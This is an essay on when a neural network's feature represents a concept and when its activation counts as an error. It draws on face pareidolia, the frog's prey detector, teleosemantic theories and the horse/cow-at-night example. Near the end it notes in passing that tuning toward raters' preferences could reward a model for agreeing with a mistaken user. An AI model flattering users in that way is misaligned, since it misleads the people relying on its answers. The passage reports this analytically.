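# When a neural network's internal feature represents a concept, and when its activation is a mistake

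## What it means for part of a network to represent something

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside trained neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. Training creates these computations by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until the network performs its task, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does. They often look at which inputs make a part respond and name the part after those inputs, as with "curve detectors" and "dog head" neurons. Such a name implies that the part represents something, and philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about what would make such a claim true.

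The claim that a part of a network represents something is harder to defend when the part also responds to something else. Suppose researchers find a part of an image network that activates on photographs of faces and hardly ever on anything else, and label it "face". They then show the network an electrical socket, two slots above a round hole, and the part activates. People also see faces in sockets, an illusion called face pareidolia, but *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) points out that they still know no one is there. We can't assume the same of a network. It may have mistaken the socket for a face, or the researchers may have mislabeled a part that was correctly responding to dark spots in a certain arrangement. The same question arises with language models, and the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example.

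### Activations, features and the tools for studying them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which researchers often call neurons. For a given input, each unit has a number called its activation, and the later, or downstream, parts of the network take a layer's activations as input. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, treated as one quantity. If the weights are 0.8 for one unit and −0.6 for another, the activation along that direction is 0.8 times the first unit's activation minus 0.6 times the second's. Researchers turned to directions because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such units polysemantic. A feature is a unit or direction that someone proposes as one meaningful part of the network.

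A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the presence of a face, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation during a run and observing how the later computation and the output change.

A sparse autoencoder helps to find candidate features in the first place. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

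a(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here a(x) is the list of activations for the input x, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each f is a number, zero for most inputs, that measures how strongly that direction contributes to the sum. Each item in the dictionary is called a latent. The sum only approximates the original activations, so the latents depend on the second network as well as the first.

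### Vehicle and content

A map consists of lines on paper that represent a territory. Philosophers draw the same distinction for brains and machines. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as a firing rate or a unit's activation, and the content is what that state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the vehicle as what interacts causally with other vehicles and eventually produces the output, and the content as the external condition that makes sense of those causal interactions.

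Interpretability researchers have used the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents in the world. Williams (2024) collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In *Zoom In*, an influential study of image networks, Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are parts of the network, but also that some neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to the dog. Williams found the same double usage in a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which uses "feature" for both the colour red and a direction in activation space.

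Usage has not settled since. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines features as properties encoded in neurons and, in the next sentence, as directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reserves "feature" for a pattern in the input. It calls the corresponding direction in the network a "feature vector" and the corresponding number a "feature activation". Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has causal effects connected with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says the word may refer to neurons, directions, dictionary elements or the nodes of circuits, all of them inside the network.

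It is clearest to use "feature" for the vehicle, the part of the network that does the representing, and "property" for what it represents. In the socket puzzle, the feature is active but the property, a face, is absent. Misrepresentation requires a vehicle with definite content and a situation in which that content does not hold, so a unit that represents nothing cannot misrepresent anything, however oddly it behaves. Researchers may also identify the property without the feature, or the feature without the property. They may establish that a network distinguishes faces from everything else without knowing which units do it, or find a unit that clearly affects the output without knowing what it represents.

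### Information, usable information, used information

In machine learning, "representation" is usually used loosely, so that any pattern of activations inside a network counts as a representation of the input. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) defend this usage as productive for engineers, who can compare and manipulate such patterns without settling what fixes their content. For philosophers, a state must play the right kind of role in the system, not merely vary with something in the world. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort these positions into three levels, from loose to strict: representations as information, as usable and as used.

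At the information level a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the input. One can put a number on this. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a response r to a property s as

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

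where H(s) is the uncertainty about s before anyone looks at the response, and I(s; r) is the amount by which the response reduces it. A value of 0 means that the response carries no information about the property, and a value of 1 that one could infer the property from it without error.

Suppose a quarter of the images in a set show faces, a quarter show sockets and half show neither, and a feature is active for every face and every socket and for nothing else. The uncertainty about whether an image shows a face is 0.81 bits. When the feature is inactive there is no face, but when it is active a face and a socket are equally likely, so on average 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain and the feature's sensitivity to faces is about 0.38. Its sensitivity to the property "face or socket" is exactly 1. If sockets are rarer, with 49 faces and one socket in every hundred images, the sensitivity to faces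 rises to about 0.93, but the sensitivity to "face or socket" is still 1.

So if information is the only standard, the best description of a feature always includes its apparent errors. The feature represented the socket all along, and its activation was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such descriptions. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. If face-like objects produced the same activity there as faces do (actual recordings show differences), the region would represent faces-or-face-like-objects at the information level. In another of their examples, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, so at this level it misrepresents nothing.

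The usable level also requires a state's information to matter for some task the system performs, to be in a form that later processing could plausibly read, or both. Either requirement makes error possible. If the task is to identify other people, a face-like response to a socket fails the task. The format can also lead to errors. Suppose the activations for faces and for sockets form two clouds of points that a curved boundary would separate perfectly but a straight one would not. A linear decoder, which can draw only straight boundaries, will classify some sockets as faces, and Baker and colleagues allow that these may count as misrepresentations.

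But someone has to choose the task and the decoder, and Baker and colleagues concede that the usable level offers no way to settle disagreements about either choice. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines an activation as representing whatever a given readout method extracts from it, and as misrepresenting when the extracted signal differs from the true one. A researcher could then turn the socket from an error into a correct answer by changing the readout, without touching the network. This definition may be adequate for comparing neural codes, but it lets the interpreter set the standard of correctness. Someone who says that a network is mistaken usually means more than that it failed a standard the interpreter chose.

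The used level requires that the state make a causal difference to what the system does. There is evidence of this for the fusiform face area, where electrical stimulation produces face-like percepts and damage impairs the recognition of faces while sparing other visual abilities. In a network, researchers can test for a causal difference by intervening on the feature. They can raise the "face" feature on a picture of a tree and see whether the later layers begin to respond as if the picture contained a face, or hold the feature at zero while the network processes the socket and see whether a wrong output goes away. A misrepresentation at this level is a state whose effect would have been appropriate if a face had been there. Baker and colleagues also allow for misuse, in which the state carries accurate, readable information but later parts of the system handle it badly. They describe the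 person in the prism glasses this way. Harding has turned requirements of this sort into tests for language models.

Causal evidence also has limits. If intervening on a feature makes a network answer "person", the feature could represent faces, heads or people. It also matters which later part of the network uses the feature. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) reanalysed brain recordings from 22 people who had looked at faces, face-like objects and ordinary objects. Responses to face-like objects most resembled responses to real faces 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Their resemblance to responses to ordinary objects was stronger and peaked 90 milliseconds later. An early face-like activation might therefore mislead one part of a system without changing its final judgement. Baker and colleagues accept that the "user" of a representation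 can be the whole system, one of its parts or even an outside scientist, and that the content may change with the user.

They also stress that the levels are not a ranking, since each suits some research. That is fair, but the levels differ in what they let researchers say about error, and researchers tend to carry labels from one level to another. At a conference in 2024, the team asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some published at a lower level than the one they thought at, and nobody published at a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a researcher shows that a unit is informative about faces and then calls it a face detector, which implies that the rest of the network uses it as one.

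### Four readings of an unusual activation

We call an activation unusual when it does not fit the label an interpreter has given the feature and nobody has yet decided why. The "face" feature's activation on the socket is unusual, and it can be interpreted in four ways.

One reading is that the feature represents faces and has misrepresented a socket as a face. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe the general case, in which a network's computation almost matches a simple causal model but treats two different inputs as the same, and the network then gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that such a network misrepresented the inputs and that this helps to explain its answer. This reading needs grounds, independent of the socket, for saying that the feature represents faces, and training may supply some. Gupta and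 Dobs trained five image networks with the same design on different tasks. In the network trained both to recognise individual faces and to categorise objects, the pixels that favoured the answer "face" for a face-like object lay chiefly where the illusory eyes and mouth were. The other four networks did not rely on the eyes in this way. Mistaking an object for a face because of its "eyes" and "mouth" looks like a real error by the standard of that training, although a map of influential pixels does not locate the error in any particular feature.

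The label given to a feature may also be wrong or too narrow. Pohl and colleagues give the example of researchers who look for a representation of ripeness using a variety of apple that is red when ripe. They find activity that tracks ripeness but in fact represents colour, and only a variety that can be green when ripe will reveal this. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, ran a test of this kind on the "face cells" of macaque monkeys. They recorded from the temporal cortex of eight animals and found that sites that preferred faces to other objects also preferred face-like objects to matched objects of the same kind. Then they cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them. This nearly abolished the illusion for human viewers, whose ratings of how easily they saw a face fell from 7.2 to 1.8 on a scale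 from 0 to 10. The face cells, however, kept 37% of their preference in one region and 57% in another. When the team showed the pieces separately, those with the "eyes" produced about three quarters of the original preference.

The results suggest that these cells respond largely to eye-like parts. If so, their response to a socket is not an error, because a socket has such parts. A defender of the old label could reply that the cells still detect faces, but do so crudely, by their eye-like parts, and will therefore make mistakes. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the rest of the brain does with the signal, which the recordings do not show.

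The feature may also represent more than one concept. Olah and colleagues described a unit that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars, and they denied that these share some subtle property. If the "face" feature were like that, its label would be true but incomplete. This reading is too easy to adopt, since anyone can rescue a label by adding "or sockets" to it. Barez and colleagues guard against this by including a causal condition in their definition of a polysemantic unit. The unit's activation must be large for both concepts, and intervening on it must affect the behaviour associated with each. A feature would not qualify if its activation by sockets made the network behave as if the input contained a face.

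The last possibility is that the measuring tool is at fault. A probe that researchers trained on faces and landscapes may have learned to detect round dark spots, while the network itself clearly distinguishes faces from sockets. With sparse autoencoders, Williams and colleagues note that the number of latents and how fine-grained they are depend on how experimenters set up the autoencoder, and that experimenters lack a principled basis for preferring one result. The wording of a question can also affect what researchers find. Chen and colleagues showed vision models thousands of pictures of face-like objects and asked whether each was human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. When they described the categories as kinds of face, Qwen2-VL answered "human" for 51% of the face-like regions in a test set of 400 pictures, which might look like the illusion people experience. But it gave the same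 answer for 59% of the regions after the experimenters had scrambled them, and for every patch of plain colour. When they used the category names alone, the figure for plain patches dropped to zero. Chen and colleagues studied answers, not internal features, but a response that changes this much with the wording of the question is poor evidence of what the model represents.

More than one of the four readings can be true of the same activation. For example, a slightly wrong label and a poor probe can together hide a real mistake. Nine cases, from the frog's prey detector to features in large language models, test how well the four readings can be told apart.

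## The frog's prey detector and the problem of error

A frog will starve when surrounded by food that does not move, and it will leap at almost any small object that does. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes these habits and reports recordings from the frog's optic nerve. The recordings gave philosophers a simpler version of the puzzle about faces and sockets. When a frog snaps at a pellet, a cell in its eye may have misrepresented the pellet as a fly, or it may have correctly represented a small, dark, moving thing.

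### What the cells respond to

The team recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, each of which carries the output of one cell in the retina. They placed the frog's eye at the centre of a metal hemisphere and used magnets to slide objects over the hemisphere's inner surface. Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups, which responded to sharp contrast, to the curved outlines of small dark objects, to moving edges and to dimming. Philosophers have written about the cells that respond to curved outlines, which the team called "net convexity detectors".

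Each convexity detector responds only to what happens in a small patch of the visual field. When the team moved a dark square slightly wider than the patch across it, the cell responded if a corner was in front but not if a straight edge was. It responded most strongly to dark objects about half as wide as the patch, and hardly at all to objects lighter than their background. When the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, the cell did not respond. It responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

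Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers". They also gave a more cautious rule for deciding what a fibre measures, which was to find the quality that excites it most and name that quality. If the cell is a bug perceiver, it makes a mistake when it responds to a moving pellet of the right size. Under the cautious rule the same response is correct, because the pellet has as much of the exciting quality as a fly does. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't settle which description is right, because both are compatible with the response.

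The experiment also did not trace how the cells' activity leads to a snap, because the frogs lay still on a cork platform under a damp cloth. Philosophers usually simplify the case by supposing that small, dark, moving things cause a single internal state in the frog, R, which makes the tongue shoot out.

### Causes, learning and the disjunction problem

The pellet is another case of the disjunction problem, which Fodor (1984) raised in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* against theories that base content on causes alone. Flies and pellets both cause R, so on such a theory R represents "fly or pellet" and is accurate even when a pellet causes it.

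The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to avoid the problem of error in 1981. His basic notion was indication, which excludes error by definition. In a later version of the definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state R indicates a condition C only if C holds and the probability of C, given R and suitable background conditions, is 1. To make room for error, Dretske separated a learning period from what comes after it. During learning, a teacher makes sure that only the right things, such as flies, cause R, so that R comes to carry the information that a fly is present. If a pellet causes R after the learning period, R is false.

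Fodor objected that no clear moment separates learning a symbol from using it, and that the proposal allows errors only in states that an animal has learned. The second point makes the proposal hard to apply to the frog, since Lettvin and colleagues took its detectors to be "genetically built in". Fodor's main objection was that if a pellet causes R after the learning period, a pellet would presumably have caused R during it too, had one turned up. The learner therefore acquired a disposition to respond to flies or pellets, so R again represents "fly or pellet". Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the response to a pellet. But then the teacher's intentions determine what R represents, so the theory assumes a mind whose states are already about something, when it was meant to explain how any state can be.

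Fodor proposed a different solution in 1987, which Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, states as a pair of conditions. Applied to flies and pellets, they say that R represents flies if

- pellets would not cause R if flies did not, and
- flies would still cause R if pellets did not.

The link between pellets and R then depends on the link between flies and R, but not the other way round, so philosophers call the theory asymmetric dependence. The theory reflects the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses.

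The frog doesn't seem to meet these conditions. Stopping flies from causing R would presumably require stopping the frog from responding to small, dark, moving things, and pellets would then have no effect either, as the theory requires. But stopping pellets from causing R would require the same change, and flies would then have no effect. Neither link depends on the other, and both depend on the frog's response to small, dark, moving things. The theory therefore supports "small, dark, moving thing" as the content of R, and the frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly.

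### What the detector is for

In 1984 Fodor conceded that people have firm intuitions about error only where something has a purpose. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both air temperature and body temperature, and nothing makes one of these the temperature the coin represents and the other interference. A thermometer can give a wrong reading because its purpose is to measure air temperature.

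Unlike a thermometer, whose purpose comes from people, a part of an organism can get its function from natural selection. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that led selection to favour them. The part keeps this function even when it fails to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, though it may secrete none. In 1986 Dretske used such functions to explain error. On his account, a state represents the condition it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. Theories built on this idea are called function-based theories of content, or teleosemantics.

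Dretske also saw that it can be unclear what a detector has the function of indicating, and therefore whether it has made an error. His example was ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, they have misrepresented where it is. But they may only have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Selection favoured indicating both, since the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

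Dretske responded by requiring learning again, but in a different way. In his view, a creature's states have definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then its states can't represent just a fixed list of cues. The frog's states, at least as philosophers usually describe the frog, would then have no definite content and so couldn't be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the requirement also raises a problem for innate perception in general, and that Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general rule.

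Dretske's account of belief still relied on learning. In Stich's summary, conditioning makes an internal state cause a movement because the state indicates some condition, and indicating that condition becomes the state's function. Cameron Buckner has since developed another theory of content that gives learning a central role. Neither account helps with a detector that the frog has from birth.

### The consumer's needs and the producer's sensitivity

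In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. The representation's content depends on how the consumer uses it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call represents a nearby leopard and the second a nearby eagle, because those are the circumstances in which the monkeys' responses would help them survive.

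The frog's visual system produces R, and the mechanism that fires the tongue consumes it. Millikan works out what R represents by asking how this mechanism helped ancestral frogs to survive. It provided them with food, and for a snap to do this in the usual way, food had to be there when R occurred. So R represents that frog food is present at a certain place and time, and a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. R can have this content even if it often occurs without food, as long as the two coincided often enough for the frog's ancestors to benefit.

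In Karen Neander's producer-based theory, R represents whatever the visual system was selected to respond to by producing R. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that ancestral frogs had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. Frogs' eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement, and selection favoured this sensitivity because things that looked this way were often nutritious. R therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing, and the pellet is one. Neander adds a further condition so that R doesn't represent just the light on the retina. R represents the object because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse.

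Manolo Martínez has proposed a third content. R represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes together with being nutritious, which yields something like "fly". The three contents give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| What R represents | Fly | Edible pellet | Inedible pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
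| Frog food (Millikan) | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Fly (Martínez) | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A frog with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will attack an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander can say that such a frog misrepresents them as small, dark, moving things. This example matters because critics have worried that her theory leaves too little room for error.

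Neander and Millikan disagree about the inedible pellet although they accept the same evolutionary history. Eyes that responded to small, dark, moving things helped frogs to catch them, the catch often fed the frogs, and well-fed frogs left more offspring. Selection favoured the detector for its part in this whole sequence, so the fact that R has a function does not determine which step R represents. In 1990 Fodor made a related objection by imagining a habitat in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Selection for catching flies would then also be selection for catching small, dark, moving things, and the content of R would depend on which description we chose. Millikan can give a definite answer only by giving priority to the consumer of R, and Neander only by giving priority to its producer, and each needs a separate argument for that priority.

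Paul Pietroski argued against Millikan's choice with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a pleasant internal state caused by red things. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see something red, such as the rising sun, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, yet a kimu with the mutation would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red, which seems to explain this behaviour better.

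Millikan accepts the result for the kimu and distinguishes the properties that cause a state from those it represents. Nutritional value is invisible, so if states could represent only the properties that cause them, it would be hard to see how an animal's perception could represent food. Neander replies that vision scientists explain what the frog's visual system does in terms of visible properties, and that they generally take vision to represent the surface features of objects before anything deeper.

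Both sides have a point, because they want to explain different things. "Small, dark, moving thing" helps to explain how the frog's visual system picks out a target, while "frog food" helps to explain why snapping keeps frogs alive and what has gone wrong when a frog swallows something useless. Bergman has argued that the content of R is mildly indeterminate between such candidates, in a way that resembles vagueness, and that this is why philosophers still disagree about the frog. This diagnosis is plausible, and it means that whether the frog made a mistake may have no single answer until someone specifies what the answer is supposed to explain.

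Theories that start from the producer can also disagree about what a state represents. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier finds that theories requiring a state to have the function of being caused by a property assign different contents from theories requiring only that it have the function of varying with the property. After about thirty years of such proposals, *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* still listed indeterminacy among the objections that nobody had satisfactorily answered.

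### Getting it wrong every time

Asymmetric dependence and the function-based theories were meant to allow for occasional mistakes. Mendelovici asks whether a state could be wrong in the same way every time, and calls this reliable misrepresentation. The idea relies on the statistical distinction between reliability and validity. An admissions test is reliable but not valid if it gives each student much the same score on every attempt but fails to measure academic ability. Similarly, a state may occur reliably in certain circumstances without ever being true. If objects have no colours, as some philosophers believe, a ripe tomato looks red every time and the experience is always mistaken.

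An occasional mistake is easier to explain than a constant one because the correct cases can determine what the state represents. If R represents frog food, it does so because R coincided with food when ancestral frogs fed themselves, so R is mistaken when it responds to a pellet. A state that is always wrong has no correct cases. Suppose that R represents a property P but always occurs with another property, Q, instead. R may still be very useful. For example, drivers can find a car that looks red in a car park as long as it looks the same each time, whether or not it is really red. If R is useful to animals now, it was probably useful to their ancestors, and for them too it occurred with Q. A function-based theory then implies that R represents Q and was never mistaken.

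Asymmetric dependence leads to a similar result. For R to represent P, it requires that Q would not cause R if P did not. But nothing actually has P, so P never causes R, while Q does. Mendelovici calls these theories tracking theories because they base content on causes or correlations in favourable conditions. A state can't be false in those conditions, so whenever a state misrepresents, something else must also have gone wrong.

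Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that function-based theories allow for more systematic error than this suggests. Cockroaches have fine hairs that detect rapid air movements and trigger an escape. According to such a theory, the resulting neural state represents a predator, although most of the time there is probably none. Selection can favour a detector like this because missing one predator does more harm than many needless escapes. *More about Error* gives the similar example of a field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks. A fast system with many false alarms may serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate one.

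But the cockroach's alarm is sometimes true. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) therefore tightened the definition so that every attribution of the property must be false. Artiga's example of a toad raised in a laboratory, where the only small moving things are nutritious pellets, comes closer to this standard. If the toad's prey detector represents flies, the toad is wrong all its life. But this error depends on a change of environment and would not last. If toads lived on pellets for enough generations, selection would favour the detector for finding pellets, and it would come to represent pellets. In Mendelovici's "clean" cases, the misrepresentation is useful and remains stable over generations.

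Artiga agrees that function-based theories rule out clean cases, but doesn't see this as a problem. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, it obviously can't represent something else instead. Mendelovici replies that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from a theory, and gives two reasons for thinking this one is unacceptable.

One reason is that the theory would prove too easily that colours exist. People have experiences of red, and these experiences are useful in the way the theory requires, so it would follow that red things exist, or once did. Mendelovici argues that to find out whether tomatoes are red, one should examine tomatoes. Artiga replies that, in a function-based theory, people can't know by introspection alone what their experiences represent. They need scientific work to find out which property explains the selection of colour vision.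 If there were no such property, colour experiences would not represent anything, and so would not misrepresent anything either. Artiga admits that this is not an attractive view, but it does answer the objection.

The other reason concerns psychological explanation, and here Artiga's position is weaker. People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, but they may also infer from its heaviness that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. Mendelovici suggests that the feeling may represent heaviness as a property the dictionary has in itself, while actually tracking a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. This would explain both why the feeling is useful and why the inference fails. On a function-based theory, the feeling must be accurate, because tracking the relation is what made it useful, so the mistake must lie entirely in the inference. That may be the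 right account of heaviness, but the theory settles in advance what seems to be a question for psychologists.

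## A "horse" feature that activates for a cow at night

Function-based theories of content may be easier to apply to neural networks than to frogs, because engineers know what data they trained a network on and what they trained it to do, while nobody can observe how natural selection shaped the frog's prey detector. John Wentworth and Steve Petersen (2025) discuss how to apply these theories to networks in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Their example, which Petersen, a philosopher, tentatively traces to Fodor, is of someone who looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse.

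Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replaces the person with a denoising network, which is trained to remove noise from pictures. Suppose one direction in the network represents horses, and a noisy picture of a cow at night activates that direction. The network may then clean up the picture as if it showed a horse.

A researcher who only looks for correlations would probably misdescribe this feature. Suppose a set of 1,000 pictures contains 100 horses and 50 cows at night, and the feature activates for 90 of the horses, 30 of the night cows and nothing else. A quarter of the pictures that activate it show cows, so the researcher may call it polysemantic. Another researcher, who wants a feature that activates for horses and only horses, may reject it. If the feature does represent horses, both have treated the network's mistakes as evidence of what the feature means.

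Correlational theories can allow for misrepresentation, so Wentworth goes slightly too far in concluding that correlational methods don't address it at all. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche consider a theory on which a belief has a proposition as its content exactly when the two are positively correlated. The correlation needn't be perfect, so the belief can be false. By this standard the feature can represent horses, which make up 10% of all the pictures and 75% of those that activate it, and its 30 activations for cows are errors. But "horse or cow at night" also meets the standard, with 15% of all the pictures and 100% of those that activate the feature. The theory therefore allows for error but doesn't settle whether the cow activations are errors. Sober and colleagues look to natural selection to explain why an organism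 might form a belief with the content "X" and not "X or Y", whereas Wentworth and Petersen look to a network's training.

### What training optimised the feature to do

In their proposal, a feature represents horses if training optimised it to activate exactly when horses are present. The optimisation may have been imperfect, so the feature can represent horses and still activate for a cow. Researchers would then have to study how training shaped a feature as well as what it does in the finished network. Wentworth isn't convinced that this is the right account of content, but thinks it at least shows that the problem is tractable.

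The mathematics of training makes the idea more exact. Engineers define a loss L, a number that is higher the worse the network's output is, and an algorithm repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a single example, the change in a weight w that affects the output only through the feature f is

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂f × ∂f/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The term ∂L/∂f measures how fast the loss would rise if the feature became slightly more active. If it is positive for a picture of a cow at night, the change makes the feature less active for that picture. Training can therefore put pressure on a single feature, which one commenter on the dialogue doubted.

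The commenter had good reason for the doubt, though, because a network could recognise objects perfectly with features such as "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Suppose a second feature activates for cows at night and cancels the horse feature's effect on the output. The network then gives the right answer, ∂L/∂f is close to zero for those pictures, and training leaves the horse feature as it is. "Horse or cow at night" is then at least as good a description as "horse" of what training optimised the feature to do. Researchers could check this by measuring ∂L/∂f for night cows in copies of the network saved during training. If it was near zero throughout, training was not pushing the feature towards horses alone.

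What counts as an error also depends on what raises the loss. A classifier trains on labelled pictures, and its loss is high when it gives a picture's label a low probability. If the training pictures included cows at night labelled "cow", and nothing cancelled the horse feature's effect, its activations for them raised the loss. Training reduced these activations without eliminating them, and those that remain are errors by the standard of the training. If the labellers also mistook the cows for horses, the activations lowered the loss, and "horse or cow at night" better describes what training optimised the feature to detect.

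The training set may also have contained no cows at night. In that case, nothing would have selected against the response to cows, which another commenter on the dialogue saw as an objection to basing functions on past selection. The response to cows is a side effect of the response to horses, and "horse" and "animal with a horse-like outline" explain the feature's success in training equally well. The classifier's history therefore doesn't settle which of the two the feature represents, and the frog's history leaves the same kind of question open.

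Petersen suspects that a classifier's mistakes always depend on an outside standard. When it labels a raccoon as a cat, we call this a mistake because we think it should pick out real cats, much as a false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents something only because of how readers understand it. He is looking for a standard by which a system can be wrong "by its own lights". Training labels may come closer to providing one than he allows. People chose the labels, but the labels then shaped the network's weights, and no later interpretation can change that history, so a standard that came from people can still belong to the network.

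For a language model trained only to predict the next word, the standard for a mistake concerns text. Suppose a story describes a large animal in a dark field, and 70% of such passages continue with "horse" and 30% with "cow". The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The average loss is lowest when the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.7 and "cow" 0.3. A network that does this has predicted the text as well as it could, even if the animal turns out to be a cow, or if the next word is "horse" only because the narrator is mistaken. Giving "horse" a probability of 0.99 would be an error about how such stories continue, not about the animal.

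Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that next-word training gives a model only the task of predicting text, because such training wouldn't correct a false continuation that was also the most likely one.

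A feature inside the model might still represent horses as a means of predicting text. Williams notes that a model could predict the words of someone with poor geography by starting from the real capital and adjusting its answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in lowering the loss, and argues that language models build internal models, for example of board game positions, to help lower it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful, because it is hard to find a world-involving function in the task of predicting missing words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even states that track the world come from text prediction, not from "truth-governed inquiry".

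A comparison with the heart supports the optimists in principle. Natural selection depends only on survival and reproduction, but hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is how they helped animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, a feature could have the function of tracking horses if that is how it helped to predict text. But we would need evidence that it helped in this way, since tracking how people use the word "horse" might have helped just as much.

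Engineers often tune a language model further after this stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, engineers train a second network to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers score well on the second network. The people ranking the answers are often told to prefer truthful ones. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements, though its proximate function is still to predict the next word or part of a word. On their view, if the model outputs "there is a horse in the field" when there is only a cow, it has failed in its ultimate function and misrepresented the field. Williams agrees that such tuning selects answers because of what they mean.

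This standard applies to the model's answers, and applying it to a feature requires more evidence. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises a later version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, in which an internal state must carry information about the world and have a selection history that gives it the function of carrying that information. A horse feature that formed during next-word training gets such a history from tuning only if tuning strengthened or preserved the feature because it helped the model give true answers.

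The standard also depends on the people who rank the answers. If they also mistake the cow for a horse, tuning rewards the answer "horse". If they prefer answers that agree with the user, a model that tells a mistaken user "yes, it's a horse" is doing what tuning rewarded, whatever its features represent.

### Predictions that turn out wrong

One commenter on the dialogue rejected the appeal to optimisation altogether, arguing that people can be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet even though the difference did not particularly matter to their ancestors' survival. For this commenter, the horse activation is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch will reveal. If it leads the network to expect brown fur and black-and-white patches equally, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the activation means. If the network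 confidently expects a horse, the torch shows that it was wrong. Wentworth wrote that a related comment, which treated beliefs as being about future observations, was much closer to his own view than the function-based account was.

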